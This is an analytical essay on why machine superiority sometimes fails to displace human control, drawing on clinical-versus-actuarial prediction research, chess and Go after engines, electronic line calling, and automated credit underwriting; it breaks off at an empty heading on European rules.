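# When does machine superiority fail to displace human control of a domain?

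## What does it mean for a machine to be better while people stay in control?

Machines now outperform qualified people at many kinds of judgement, but people have handed over the work in only some fields. *Superiority* here means that a machine makes fewer errors than qualified people do, or less serious ones. Lenders handed much of the work of judging loan applicants to statistical scores, and trading firms handed much of their buying and selling to algorithms. But people still play each other in chess tournaments, although computers have been stronger than any human player for years, and radiologists still sign the reports on scans that software can also read. The question is why superiority leads to a handover in one field and not in another.

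The puzzle is much older than modern AI. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who predicted how 3,000 parolees would do by counting how many of 21 facts about each, such as age and number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every parolee.

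Comparisons like this accumulated over the following decades. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 of them statistically in a meta-analysis. Each study compared at least one human judgement with at least one mechanical prediction, meaning the output of a formula, table or program that always gives the same answer for the same data. The predictions covered medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violation and the bankruptcy of firms. Some of the human judges had no relevant experience, and others were medical specialists.

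Grove and colleagues excluded studies in which the experts and the formula judged different people, and comparisons in which the experts could decline hard cases but the formula had to answer them all. In most of the studies they kept, the expert had more information than the formula, and in none did the formula have more, so the design, if anything, favored the experts.

On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the expert in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly level. In their own account of the project, Grove and Meehl count 64 wins for the formula, 64 draws and 8 wins for the expert, where a win means a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. They looked for a common feature in the 8 that might identify an area where experts should make the predictions,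 but found none. The experts' experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl argue that a draw should count in the formula's favour, since the formula usually costs less.

Grove and Meehl wrote that after 66 years of such findings, most professionals still relied on their own judgement. The *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009) was sent to 491 American clinical psychologists. Of the 183 who replied, 98% used their own judgement and 31% used a mechanical method. Those who avoided formulas most often called them conceptually misguided. The response rate was low, and the figures count who used each method at all, not how often. But Fokkema, Smits and colleagues wrote in *Connecting clinical and actuarial prediction with rule-based methods* (2015) that clinicians still had not widely adopted the formulas.

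### Better at what?

One reply is that the comparisons were set up in the machine's favor. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that the studies in this tradition share three conditions: a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and scoring by averages. A statistical rule wins almost by definition under those conditions.

Group together all the people with the same recorded facts, and let *q* be the fraction of the group for whom the outcome occurred (say, a return to prison). A rule that sees only those facts has to give the whole group a single prediction, *p*. Write *S*(*p*, 1) for the penalty when the outcome occurs and *S*(*p*, 0) for the penalty when it does not. The group's average penalty is then

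*q* · *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · *S*(*p*, 0)

That expression includes nothing about any particular person. If the penalty is the squared error, the best prediction is *p* = *q*, the rate a clerk would get by carefully counting old cases. As long as the future resembles the past, that rate will score close to the best available.

This explanation is incomplete, because most of the experts in the 136 studies had extra information and were free to use it, yet experts with such information seldom predicted better. Paul Meehl, who started the modern debate with a book in 1954, showed why it should help with the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. An expert who knows about the leg should predict better than a table of past Fridays. Recht's point does apply to the scope of the studies, which compared only one step of the work, prediction from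 a fixed file. Somebody still has to choose the question, examine the person, write down the facts and act on the answer. Recht notes that Meehl himself thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

A machine may be better on a test, in real use, or across the whole job, so the claim that it is better needs a qualifier.

Superiority on a test is the easiest kind to show. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, outperforming a group of experienced physicians. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the physicians were 21 generalists who scored 19.9% while working without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Neither the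 system nor the physicians were tested on patients in a clinic.

A machine's performance in real use also depends on the people working with it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compared large language models working alone with members of the public who used the same models. Given the full written scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group. Some users left out symptoms, the models misread some questions, and users did not always follow good suggestions. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are several generations old, so the size of the gap may well have changed, but testing a model on complete written scenarios still doesn't measure how well people do when they use it.

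It is much harder for a machine to be better at a whole job than at one part of it. Suppose a garage buys a program that names engine faults from a sound recording. Out of 100 noisy cars, it gets 5 wrong and the mechanic gets 15 wrong. But 20 of those cars also have a silent fault, such as a corroded fuel line. The mechanic, who puts every car on the lift, finds 18 of these, while the program, which has only the recording, finds none. The program is therefore worse at the whole job, with 25 errors to the mechanic's 17, and missing a corroded fuel line is more serious than misnaming a rattle. A sensible owner would use the program to name the noises and keep the mechanic for everything else, which would reduce the total to 7 errors.

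### The right to decide and control of the decision

Even when a person keeps the job, it may be unclear who is deciding. The standard terms for this come from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which distinguishes *formal authority*, the recognised right to make a decision, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but usually little control of it.

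Their model has a boss and a subordinate choosing a project. The boss can always overrule the subordinate, but neither knows at the start which project is best, and finding out takes effort. The boss finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who knows the answer picks the best project and earns *B*. A boss who does not know accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice could turn out far worse. That proposal is worth α*B* to the boss on average, where α runs up to 1 and measures how closely the two sides' interests match. The boss's expected payoff is

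*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α*B* − the cost of the boss's effort

Each extra unit of *E* is therefore worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to the boss. In an invented example where α is 0.9, checking is worth 0.55*B* if the subordinate finds the answer half the time, and about 0.15*B* if the subordinate finds it 95% of the time. The better informed the subordinate is, the less the boss gains by checking, and a boss who has not checked has no grounds for overruling anyone. The boss keeps formal authority, but real authority moves to the party with the information.

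Overload and urgency have the same effect, since both make checking harder. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners of a doctoral thesis, who usually have to accept it if they get involved only once the text is finished.

The theory is about human subordinates, and part of it concerns their motivation to take the initiative, which has no obvious counterpart in a credit score. The part about information applies to machines with little difficulty. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies it to AI systems that advise managers: a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while the managers keep the right to approve. Unlike the 1997 model, Park's account also includes the company that sells the system. That company has already limited which recommendations the system can produce, so it may hold some of the control.

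*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, also argues that authority attaches to particular actions, so permission to propose is separate from permission to approve, carry out or stop. It warns that a human checkpoint can become ceremonial because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The person at the checkpoint may then take the blame for results they could not meaningfully control. These are arguments about what can happen. Studies would have to measure how often reviewers replace a machine's output with their own decision (an *override*) and whether doing so improves the result.

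### A ladder of control

Between a machine that only advises and a machine that runs unattended there are several intermediate arrangements. Five rungs cover most of them.

| Rung | What the person does | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Decides, and may ignore the machine | A satnav suggests a route and the driver picks one |
| Required sign-off | Approves each output before it takes effect | Tax software fills in a return, which the taxpayer must approve before it goes off |
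| Supervision with power to stop | Watches the machine act and can interrupt it | Cruise control holds a car's speed until the driver presses a pedal |
| Control of rules and limits only | Sets the terms in advance and leaves individual cases alone | A thermostat switches the heating on and off around a temperature that the household chose |
| Full delegation | Neither sets the rules nor watches the cases | A mail filter discards junk unseen and revises its own criteria as new mail arrives |

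*Delegation* means letting a machine's output take effect without a person deciding the individual case, so it begins at the third rung. Full delegation is rare because somebody can nearly always switch the machine off or stop buying it.

The third rung offers less protection than it seems to. Aghion and Tirole analyse a version of it called contingent delegation, in which the subordinate starts work without asking and the boss can stop the project later, though stopping it causes some loss. The boss steps in only when carrying on would cause a greater loss, so small errors go through even when the boss notices them. Similarly, a person with a stop button can prevent disasters they see coming in time, but does little for everyday quality.

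A system's official rung may also differ from its real one. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' experience with AI in three fields, found that clinicians routinely weighed software suggestions and often overruled them. In finance, automated underwriting systems issued approvals and denials, which staff passed on to customers. In management, some systems only made recommendations, which sounds like the bottom rung, but the organisation expected people to follow them and made anyone who departed from one justify it. The manager keeps formal authority there, but using it takes effort and perhaps harms their reputation, while following the recommendation does neither.

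### What counts as a brake

A *brake* is anything that slows or blocks delegation even though the machine is superior. In the garage, keeping the mechanic to inspect cars on the lift doesn't involve a brake, because the program can't do that work. But the program is better at naming the noises, with 5 errors per 100 compared with the mechanic's 15. If the owner insists that the mechanic keep doing that job too, the reason for that choice is a brake.

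There are four competing explanations for why people still make a decision that a machine makes better on a test. The simplest is that the machine isn't better at the whole job, in which case there may be no other barrier to handing over control. If so, we would expect people to hand over the narrow task fairly readily and keep the rest, then hand over more as machines learn to do more of the work.

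People may also stay in control because of the law. A statute may require a licensed person's signature, or a firm may fear having to pay for the machine's mistakes. If the law is the reason, the same machine should have more authority in countries with looser rules, and people should suddenly delegate more to it when a rule is relaxed.

Groups with status or bargaining power, such as a profession that controls its own licensing or a union that can stop work, can also block a machine. If this is the reason people stay in control, resistance should vary with the group's strength and have little to do with the machine's error rate.

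The last possibility is that users want a human, whether or not the human is more accurate. Psychologists call it *algorithm aversion* when people prefer a human judge to an algorithm that performs at least as well. The best evidence of this preference would be customers who know both error rates and can choose either option, but still pay more or wait longer for the human.

In practice, the reasons for keeping people in control usually overlap. A rule that requires a human signature is a legal constraint, but a profession may have lobbied for it, and legislators may have agreed because voters liked the idea of a doctor or a pilot in charge. Patients who ask for a human may suspect that the machine will miss something a doctor would catch, and sometimes they will be right.

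## Why do people still play chess and Go when machines play better?

Nobody seriously disputes that machines choose better moves than people in both chess and Go. Chess programs, known as engines, overtook the best human players about twenty years ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in 2006 the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a program that ran on a desktop computer. In Go, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 a year later.

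Human chess and Go tournaments survive because sponsors and spectators pay to see a person who has to find the moves under pressure and may fail. A machine that finds better moves can't replace that. Enthusiasts also follow tournaments between engines, but most of the money is still in human play. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that large companies sponsor more than ten major professional Go tournaments per country in China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. First prize in one of them, the Japanese Kisei, is about $413,000.

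The survival of human chess and Go is probably not a case of something holding back a superior machine, because the engine is superior at only part of the job. It chooses better moves, but the job also includes being a person who chooses them. Dislike of machine judgement doesn't explain much either. Broadcasts of chess tournaments show an engine's evaluation beside the board, and viewers generally believe the engine over the grandmaster.

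### Keeping the engines out

Human contests need someone to check that humans are choosing the moves. FIDE, the world chess federation, forbids players to use outside advice during a game or to carry a phone in the playing area without permission. A player caught with an unauthorised phone normally loses the game. Organisers of top events also use metal detectors and often delay the broadcast of moves, so that an accomplice watching elsewhere can't send advice in time.

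Each of these checks guards against a way of cheating that somebody has tried or could easily try. According to the French federation, an accomplice at home ran Sébastien Feller's games at the 2010 Chess Olympiad through an engine and texted the moves to the French team's coach, who signalled them by standing behind particular tables, so Feller himself didn't need a phone. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone in a toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg, and FIDE later took away his grandmaster title.

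Officials also use statistics. They count how often a player's moves match an engine's first choice and compare the count with what is normal for a player of that strength. Suppose that a player would normally match the engine in half of all positions. Over 200 positions, taken from about eight games, the expected number of matches is 100, and, if the positions are independent, the standard deviation is

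√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1

A player who matches 130 times is more than four standard deviations above expectation, which would happen by luck about once in 90,000 tries. That is strong evidence, although a federation that screens hundreds of thousands of performances will find a few honest ones like it. But a strong player who takes one tip per game, at the critical moment, adds at most eight matches, or little more than one standard deviation, so the method mostly misses this kind of cheating even though it catches players who delegate the whole game.

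Online chess sites cannot search players, so they rely heavily on such statistics. Chess.com, the largest site, closes thousands of accounts for cheating every month. The public's preference for human play evidently does not stop players from secretly using engines. Cheats gain more as engines improve, and a phone is now all they need. Chess remains a contest between humans partly because organisers are willing to pay to police it.

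### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, which they send by post or, now, through a server. Officials could never see who or what was helping players at home, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines. Comparing correspondence chess with ordinary chess, where players can't use engines, therefore helps show how engine use affects the game.

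For a while, teams of humans and machines looked promising. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which entrants could use any help they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers against a field that included several grandmasters with engines. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with machines could matter more than the strength of the human or the computer. Although it was only one tournament, it became a favourite example for people who expected humans to remain useful partners.

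Later correspondence results are much less encouraging. Players in the world championship final face each opponent once, usually for a total of 16 games. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. Marjan Šemrl won the 24th, which ended in 2012, with six wins and ten draws, according to ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final*. Aleksandr Dronov needed only three wins to take the 29th, which ended in 2018, according to ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*. CCLA, the American correspondence league, lists three players as sharing the 31st title.

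Jon Edwards won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship with two wins, one of them through an opponent's clerical error. His account of the victory, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), describes how a hard-working player could still beat the engines of a few years earlier. In one game he found a move that a specialist opening book had overlooked. It led to a winning endgame too far ahead for engines of the time to calculate, while the move they ranked highest led to a draw. Before a 2017 game, he prepared another surprise, a move that seemed to lose a piece until the engine searched deeper.

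Those chances mostly disappeared when engines began using neural networks to evaluate positions. Edwards thought the main remaining hope was slow manoeuvring in blocked positions, with plans too long for an engine to follow. In the final, against Sergey Osipov, the plan was to make Black push one pawn down the board, which would open the way for an attack. The first part took 37 moves. Edwards believed the next part was possible too, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules of chess let a player claim a draw after 50 such moves. The game was eventually drawn in another way.

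Draws came to dominate in the 33rd final. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a post on a computer chess forum, Uski (2023) counted 55 draws among the games finished by November 2023. Another member replied that the event might have only one win, resulting from a player copying a move incorrectly. In August 2025, ICCF announced that the final had ended, reportedly with all or nearly all games drawn. That same month, 13 players shared first place in another ICCF event.

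The draws occur because chess, as far as anyone can tell, is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, and a player who checks every move with a strong engine hardly ever makes one. Players keep formal authority because they may send any move they like. But departing from the engine's choice is now much more likely to lose a game than to win one, so real authority has largely passed to the engines. People still enter these events, but the results increasingly fail to separate stronger players from weaker ones. Over-the-board chess avoids this because players still make mistakes.

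### Go after AlphaGo

Go players kept machines out of competition but used them to train. The first strong program that anyone could download, Leela, appeared in February 2017, and professionals were soon training heavily with such programs.

Human Go players seem to have improved since AlphaGo. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* describes a study in which Minkyu Shin and colleagues scored 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021 by comparing each with alternatives found by KataGo, a later and stronger program. Decision quality stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to climb after 2016–17. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Previously unrecorded moves were on average worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo and better afterwards. The researchers tested for memorisation of new sequences and concluded that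 it could not fully explain the improvement.

Choi and colleagues measured the change more closely, using 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release, the average professional move left the player with a chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%. Players made fewer serious errors, and their worst mistake in a game reduced their chance of winning by less. Young players improved more than older ones, and the gains were largest early in the game.

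In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, disputes the conclusion of Minkyu Shin and colleagues, arguing that their data suggest AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a large effect. A 30% reduction in the gap is a big change after decades of level scores, but 70% of the gap remains. Using a program to score moves is also a problem, because a player who memorises the openings the program rates highly will score better without necessarily understanding Go any better. Choi and colleagues found the largest gains in the opening, but they also found that the better moves helped players win games.

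The world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, is also the one who follows the machine most closely. He studies with the Go program KataGo every morning and tries to work out the reason for each suggestion, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), a repost of an MIT Technology Review article. His moves match the program's first choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News). These figures overstate copying, because some moves are so obvious that any good player would find them without a program. But they also average over the whole game, so they can hide much closer imitation in the opening.

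### The 2026 handicap match

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. Nobody expected an even contest, so the organisers gave Shin a two-stone handicap, placed on the board before the machine's first move. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts the resulting lead at 18.5 points. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Lee Sedol had tried something similar in private. In Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee describes losing to AI with two stones and barely winning a later game in which the machine had 20 seconds per move and he had unlimited time.

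Shin lost the first game on July 17 and said afterwards that KataGo's unexpected opening had made all the preparation useless within two moves, 羊城晚报 reported. In the second game, Shin chose a long, well-known opening sequence that used up much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. The plan worked, but Shin won by only 4.5 points after nearly five hours, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won the third game on July 21 by 11.5 points, taking the match 2–1, and received a car and 250 million won, which included the playing fee.

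The match is weak evidence about even games, which Shin still considers impossible to win against AI. In remarks reported in Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, Shin said that copying the program's moves had led to big fights and quick defeats, and that playing in one's own style mattered far more. Live in the Future subtracts the winning margins from the handicap and infers that KataGo outplayed Shin by more than 18 points in the first game, about 13.5 in the second and about 7 in the third. Three games are too few to attribute the narrowing gap to style, and Shin may simply have got used to the opponent.

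Players who copy a machine keep formal authority over every move, since nobody else can choose for them at the board, but real authority is more divided. When a professional plays a memorised sequence without knowing why it works, the program effectively chose those moves weeks earlier, and the player has no good grounds for changing them. Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, thinks something has been lost: "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted by smatovic, 2026, in *Article*). But no one can memorise a whole game of Go. Sooner or later the opponent plays something unfamiliar, and from then on the player has to judge the position alone.

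Go players must make their own decisions during a game because engine help is banned. This gives them more control than correspondence chess players, who can consult an engine at every move. The ban doesn't apply to preparation, where players have willingly given up much of their control because their rivals would otherwise beat them.

### Why sports gave up the call

Sports have treated officials differently from players. Wimbledon used line judges for 147 years. From 2007, players on the main courts could challenge a call and have a camera system settle it. In 2025 the All England Club replaced all of its line judges, around 300 of them, with cameras that call every ball, but it kept the chair umpire.

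A failure in the first year showed how little human checking was left. During a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, an operator accidentally switched off the tracking on part of the court, so the system made no call when a shot by Kartal landed out. A correct call would have given Pavlyuchenkova the game, but the umpire had the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova lost the point and then the game, but won the match. The club apologised and removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand, but did not bring back line judges.

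The French Open has kept its line judges, and its organisers cite the quality of French officiating. Clay also provides a practical reason, since the ball leaves a mark that the umpire can inspect. But other clay tournaments use electronic line calling anyway. At Madrid in 2025, Alexander Zverev photographed a mark that seemed to contradict the system's call. The call stood, and he received a warning for taking the photo. These tournaments share a surface and have access to the same technology, so accuracy alone can't explain why only some kept their line judges.

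Major League Baseball chose an arrangement between human and machine control. From the 2026 season, the umpire behind the plate still calls each pitch a ball or a strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately appeal the call to a tracking system, whose ruling is final. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. The person makes the routine decision and the machine can override it, which reverses the usual idea of human oversight.

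The trials suggest that the challenge system changes few calls. In the 2025 season at Triple-A, the level just below the major leagues, teams made about four challenges a game and won about half, so the machine reversed about two of the roughly 150 calls an umpire makes in a game. When major league teams tested the system in spring training that year, they won 52% of 1,182 challenges. Catchers, who see the pitch from just in front of the umpire, were right 56% of the time, and pitchers 41%.

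Triple-A baseball also tried having the machine call every pitch, but players and coaches preferred to have umpires make the calls and use the machine only to settle challenges. Part of the reason is that catchers practise "framing", which means receiving a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike, and full automation would make that skill worthless. Some people see framing as part of the game and others see it as a way of fooling the umpire, so the dispute is about what the players are competing at as well as how accurate the calls are.

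In tennis, whether the ball touched the line is a question of fact, and hardly anyone buys a ticket to watch line judges work. A wrong call can also take a match from the player who earned it, which damages the contest spectators paid to see. Replacing officials with accurate machines therefore makes the human contest more valuable, while replacing players makes it less valuable. This is why the same people can welcome line-calling cameras and be outraged when a chess player secretly uses an engine.

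This also limits how much reassurance chess and Go can offer about other work. A rough test is whether buyers would feel cheated to learn that a machine had done the job equally well. Chess spectators would, and so would many people who had bought a ticket to a piano recital. But a borrower mostly wants a good rate, and a patient with a suspicious shadow on a scan mostly wants to know whether it is cancer. If people remain in charge of those decisions, it cannot be mainly because of the demand for human performance that sustains chess.

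## Why did lenders hand credit decisions to statistical scores?

A borrower looking for a good rate has little reason to care who reads the application. The lender mainly wants to know how likely the borrower is to repay, and a credit score is an estimate of that chance. To build one, statisticians take the files of past borrowers, note which of them defaulted (stopped repaying), and look for the weights that best separate the defaulters from the rest. A common form is

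ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

where *p* is the predicted chance of default, each *x* is a fact about the borrower, such as years in the current job, and each *w* is the weight of that fact. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of repayment, so a higher total means a safer borrower. Lenders usually convert the total into points, choose a cutoff and approve applicants who reach it.

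Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender for the same loan. The lender earns $600 from each borrower who repays and loses $4,000 on each default. The default rate would be 2% among the 400 applicants who score 700 or more, 5% among the 300 who score 660–699, 12% among the 200 who score 620–659, and 30% among the 100 who score below 620.

| Cutoff | Approved | Defaults | Losses on defaults | Profit after losses |
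| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700 | 400 | 8 | $32,000 | $203,200 |
| 660 | 700 | 23 | $92,000 | $314,200 |
| 620 | 900 | 47 | $188,000 | $323,800 |
| None | 1,000 | 77 | $308,000 | $245,800 |

Lowering the cutoff from 660 to 620 lets 200 more people borrow and doubles the losses, but adds only $9,600 to profit. If 15% of those 200 people default instead of the forecast 12%, the lender loses $18,000 on them. The right cutoff therefore depends on how much the lender trusts the forecast and how much it wants new customers, neither of which the score can determine. Managers still chose the cutoff, which facts to count, and what interest to charge. This is the fourth rung on the ladder of control, where people set the rules and limits but don't decide individual cases.

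### How a law against discrimination favoured the machine

For most of the twentieth century, loan officers interviewed applicants and judged them from experience. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company in California to sell a statistical alternative. In 1958 they wrote to 50 of the largest American lenders, offering to explain credit scoring, and got one reply. They built their first scorecard that year for the finance company American Investments. Credit cards later made scoring more attractive, because card issuers received far more applications than loan officers could read.

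The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and a 1976 amendment added race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Automated scoring can discriminate too, but the main concern at the time was loan officers' discretion. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett et al., 2025) explains that many people saw this discretion as a way for prejudice to enter the decision.

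The amended Act even favors formulas by letting a lender use age as a predictor in an "empirically derived" credit system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as the system doesn't count old age against an applicant. To qualify, the lender has to derive the system from samples of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. The regulations call every other method, including an experienced loan officer's judgment, a "judgmental system" and restrict its use of age more tightly.

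The age rule is narrow, and two other parts of the law probably mattered more. Lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, which is easy with a scorecard because they can list the facts that lost the applicant the most points. Lenders may also have to defend a rule that never mentions race or sex but puts one group at a disadvantage. According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only business reason that courts have accepted for such a disparity. A lender with a validated scorecard already has evidence that its rule measures creditworthiness, while a lender that relies on 200 loan officers has to defend how each of them makes decisions.

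The law encouraged scoring by raising the legal risk of relying on personal judgement and defining an acceptable formula. Lenders had already been moving to scoring for 16 years, and cheaper processing would have encouraged the move even without the law.

Following the law doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Coots and colleagues audited 79,251 personal loans that an online platform had approved and priced automatically. Loans to women earned the platform 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, less than loans to any other racial group, so Black borrowers seem to have paid too little. The researchers had to estimate race and gender from names and other data, and the platform withheld its own risk score. When they trained a model on the same information, it overestimated the risk of women and underestimated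 that of Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors, but the same law that encouraged lenders to use formulas forbids it.

Mortgages followed in 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from American lenders, each introduced software for underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms). Because lenders wanted to sell their loans to these companies, the software soon set the standard for much of the market. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes the software's two possible results. "Accept" means that the loan meets the buyer's requirements without human review, and "Caution" sends it to a human underwriter.

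### An experiment with car loans

The best evidence that machines made better lending decisions comes from a large American car-loan company that mostly served people with poor credit records. From the end of 2012, it randomly assigned each application to either a human underwriter or a program that did all the same tasks. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the program's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Because the program did the underwriter's whole job in real use, this is much stronger evidence of superiority than a win on a test.

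Both figures are relative. The researchers' early draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), puts the default rate on human-underwritten loans at 23.5%, so the program's advantage was about 1.6 percentage points. Fewer of the program's borrowers defaulted even though it charged slightly higher interest, which would normally go with riskier borrowers.

The company assigned the applications at random, but the researchers could see only the roughly 140,000 loans it funded. Car dealers offer each loan to several lenders, so the program and the underwriters may have ended up with different borrowers. This doesn't undermine the profit result, since choosing borrowers is part of an underwriter's job, but it means the experiment can't show how often either side refused someone who would have repaid.

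The people and the program did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The program's advantage was largest on risky and complicated ones, where defenders of human judgement would expect experience to help most. One explanation is that people can't reliably weigh so many interacting facts, such as a past bankruptcy, heavy debts and an old car.

The underwriters also had reasons to make loans that were bad for the company. They earned commission, so they gained by winning business. The company restricted high-risk borrowers' loans above 125% of the car's value, and the draft reports a cluster of human-underwritten loans at exactly 125%, which performed especially badly. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the program was more closely aligned with the company's interests than the underwriters were. Some of its advantage might therefore have disappeared if the company had paid its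 staff differently. But the company's managers could choose between changing pay and using the program, and as their confidence in the program grew, they sent it a larger share of the applications.

### What happened in the pandemic

The experiment took place in fairly stable years. A model that learned from past borrowers may fail when conditions change, and because it handles every application the same way, it repeats the mistake across all of them, which is called a *correlated error*. Covid-19 was a severe test because millions of people lost their jobs while government payments and pauses on debt collection kept many credit scores artificially high.

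Khoei compared machine and human underwriting of American car loans before and after the pandemic began. Lenders usually send safer borrowers to the machine, so simply comparing default rates would be misleading. She therefore looked for credit scores at which the chance of automated underwriting jumps. At Nissan's finance company it rises by 16 percentage points at a score of 720, and Volkswagen's has similar jumps at 660 and 700. Borrowers scoring 719 and 721 are nearly identical, so a difference in their default rates might come from the type of underwriting.

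She found no clear difference before the pandemic. Her estimates suggest that afterwards, automated underwriting raised the chance of default by 3.6 percentage points within one year, 9.1 within two and 14.3 within three.

Those numbers look startling beside the actual default rates in her sample, which were 0.3%, 1.4% and 2.7%. They are so large because of how the method works. In the pooled data, crossing a threshold raised the share of automated loans by only about 8.4 percentage points. The method assumes that any difference in defaults across the threshold comes entirely from the borrowers who switched from a person to the machine, so it divides the difference by 0.084. A gap of just 0.3 points in defaults becomes

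0.3 / 0.084 ≈ 3.6 points

Small errors grow by the same factor. The estimates also can't apply to automated loans in general. If automation had added 14.3 points to the three-year default rate of even half the loans in the sample, more than 7% of all the loans would have defaulted.

Loan terms are another possible explanation. Before the pandemic, they didn't jump at the thresholds. Afterwards, automated loans were larger and longer than human-underwritten ones and carried higher interest. Khoei thinks this happened because the underwriters became more cautious while the automated process stayed the same. But scores such as 700 and 720 are natural places for a lender to start a special offer or relax a limit. If either company did so during the pandemic, the new terms could have caused some of the extra defaults, regardless of whether a person or a machine approved the loans.

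Her second comparison gives more believable numbers. Default rates rose more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that used both people and machines, by 1.2 percentage points within one year and 2.6 within three. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low scores or large loans relative to the car's value. The two groups of lenders differ in many other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive either. Still, both comparisons point in the same direction, and the gap at the thresholds later narrowed, as expected if the models were improving with new data.

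Together, the two studies suggest that people add most in a crisis by assessing risky borrowers, but that in normal times those are the loans on which they do worst compared with a machine. Keeping underwriters for emergencies is therefore like buying insurance, because the lender accepts worse decisions on risky loans in normal times in return for better ones in a crisis.

Lenders also need to have human underwriters in reserve before an emergency. Those that used both machines and underwriters moved only 2.6% of their loans from machines to people after the pandemic began. Khoei attributes this to limited capacity, since existing underwriters had little spare time and new ones took a long time to train. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to take over the work.

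But lenders may not need a large staff of underwriters to get much of the benefit. The underwriters in Khoei's study seem to have become stricter about loan size and length, and a manager can make the same change for every applicant by altering the rules. In the invented example, raising the cutoff from 620 to 660 would exclude the borrowers most likely to turn unprofitable in a recession. Khoei mentions research showing that some online lenders to small businesses cut back or stopped lending in March 2020 because they no longer trusted their models. Her results make a good case for having people who notice when a model has stopped working and have the power to restrict it, but a weaker case for having people read individual applications.

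### Europe's rule against fully automated decisions

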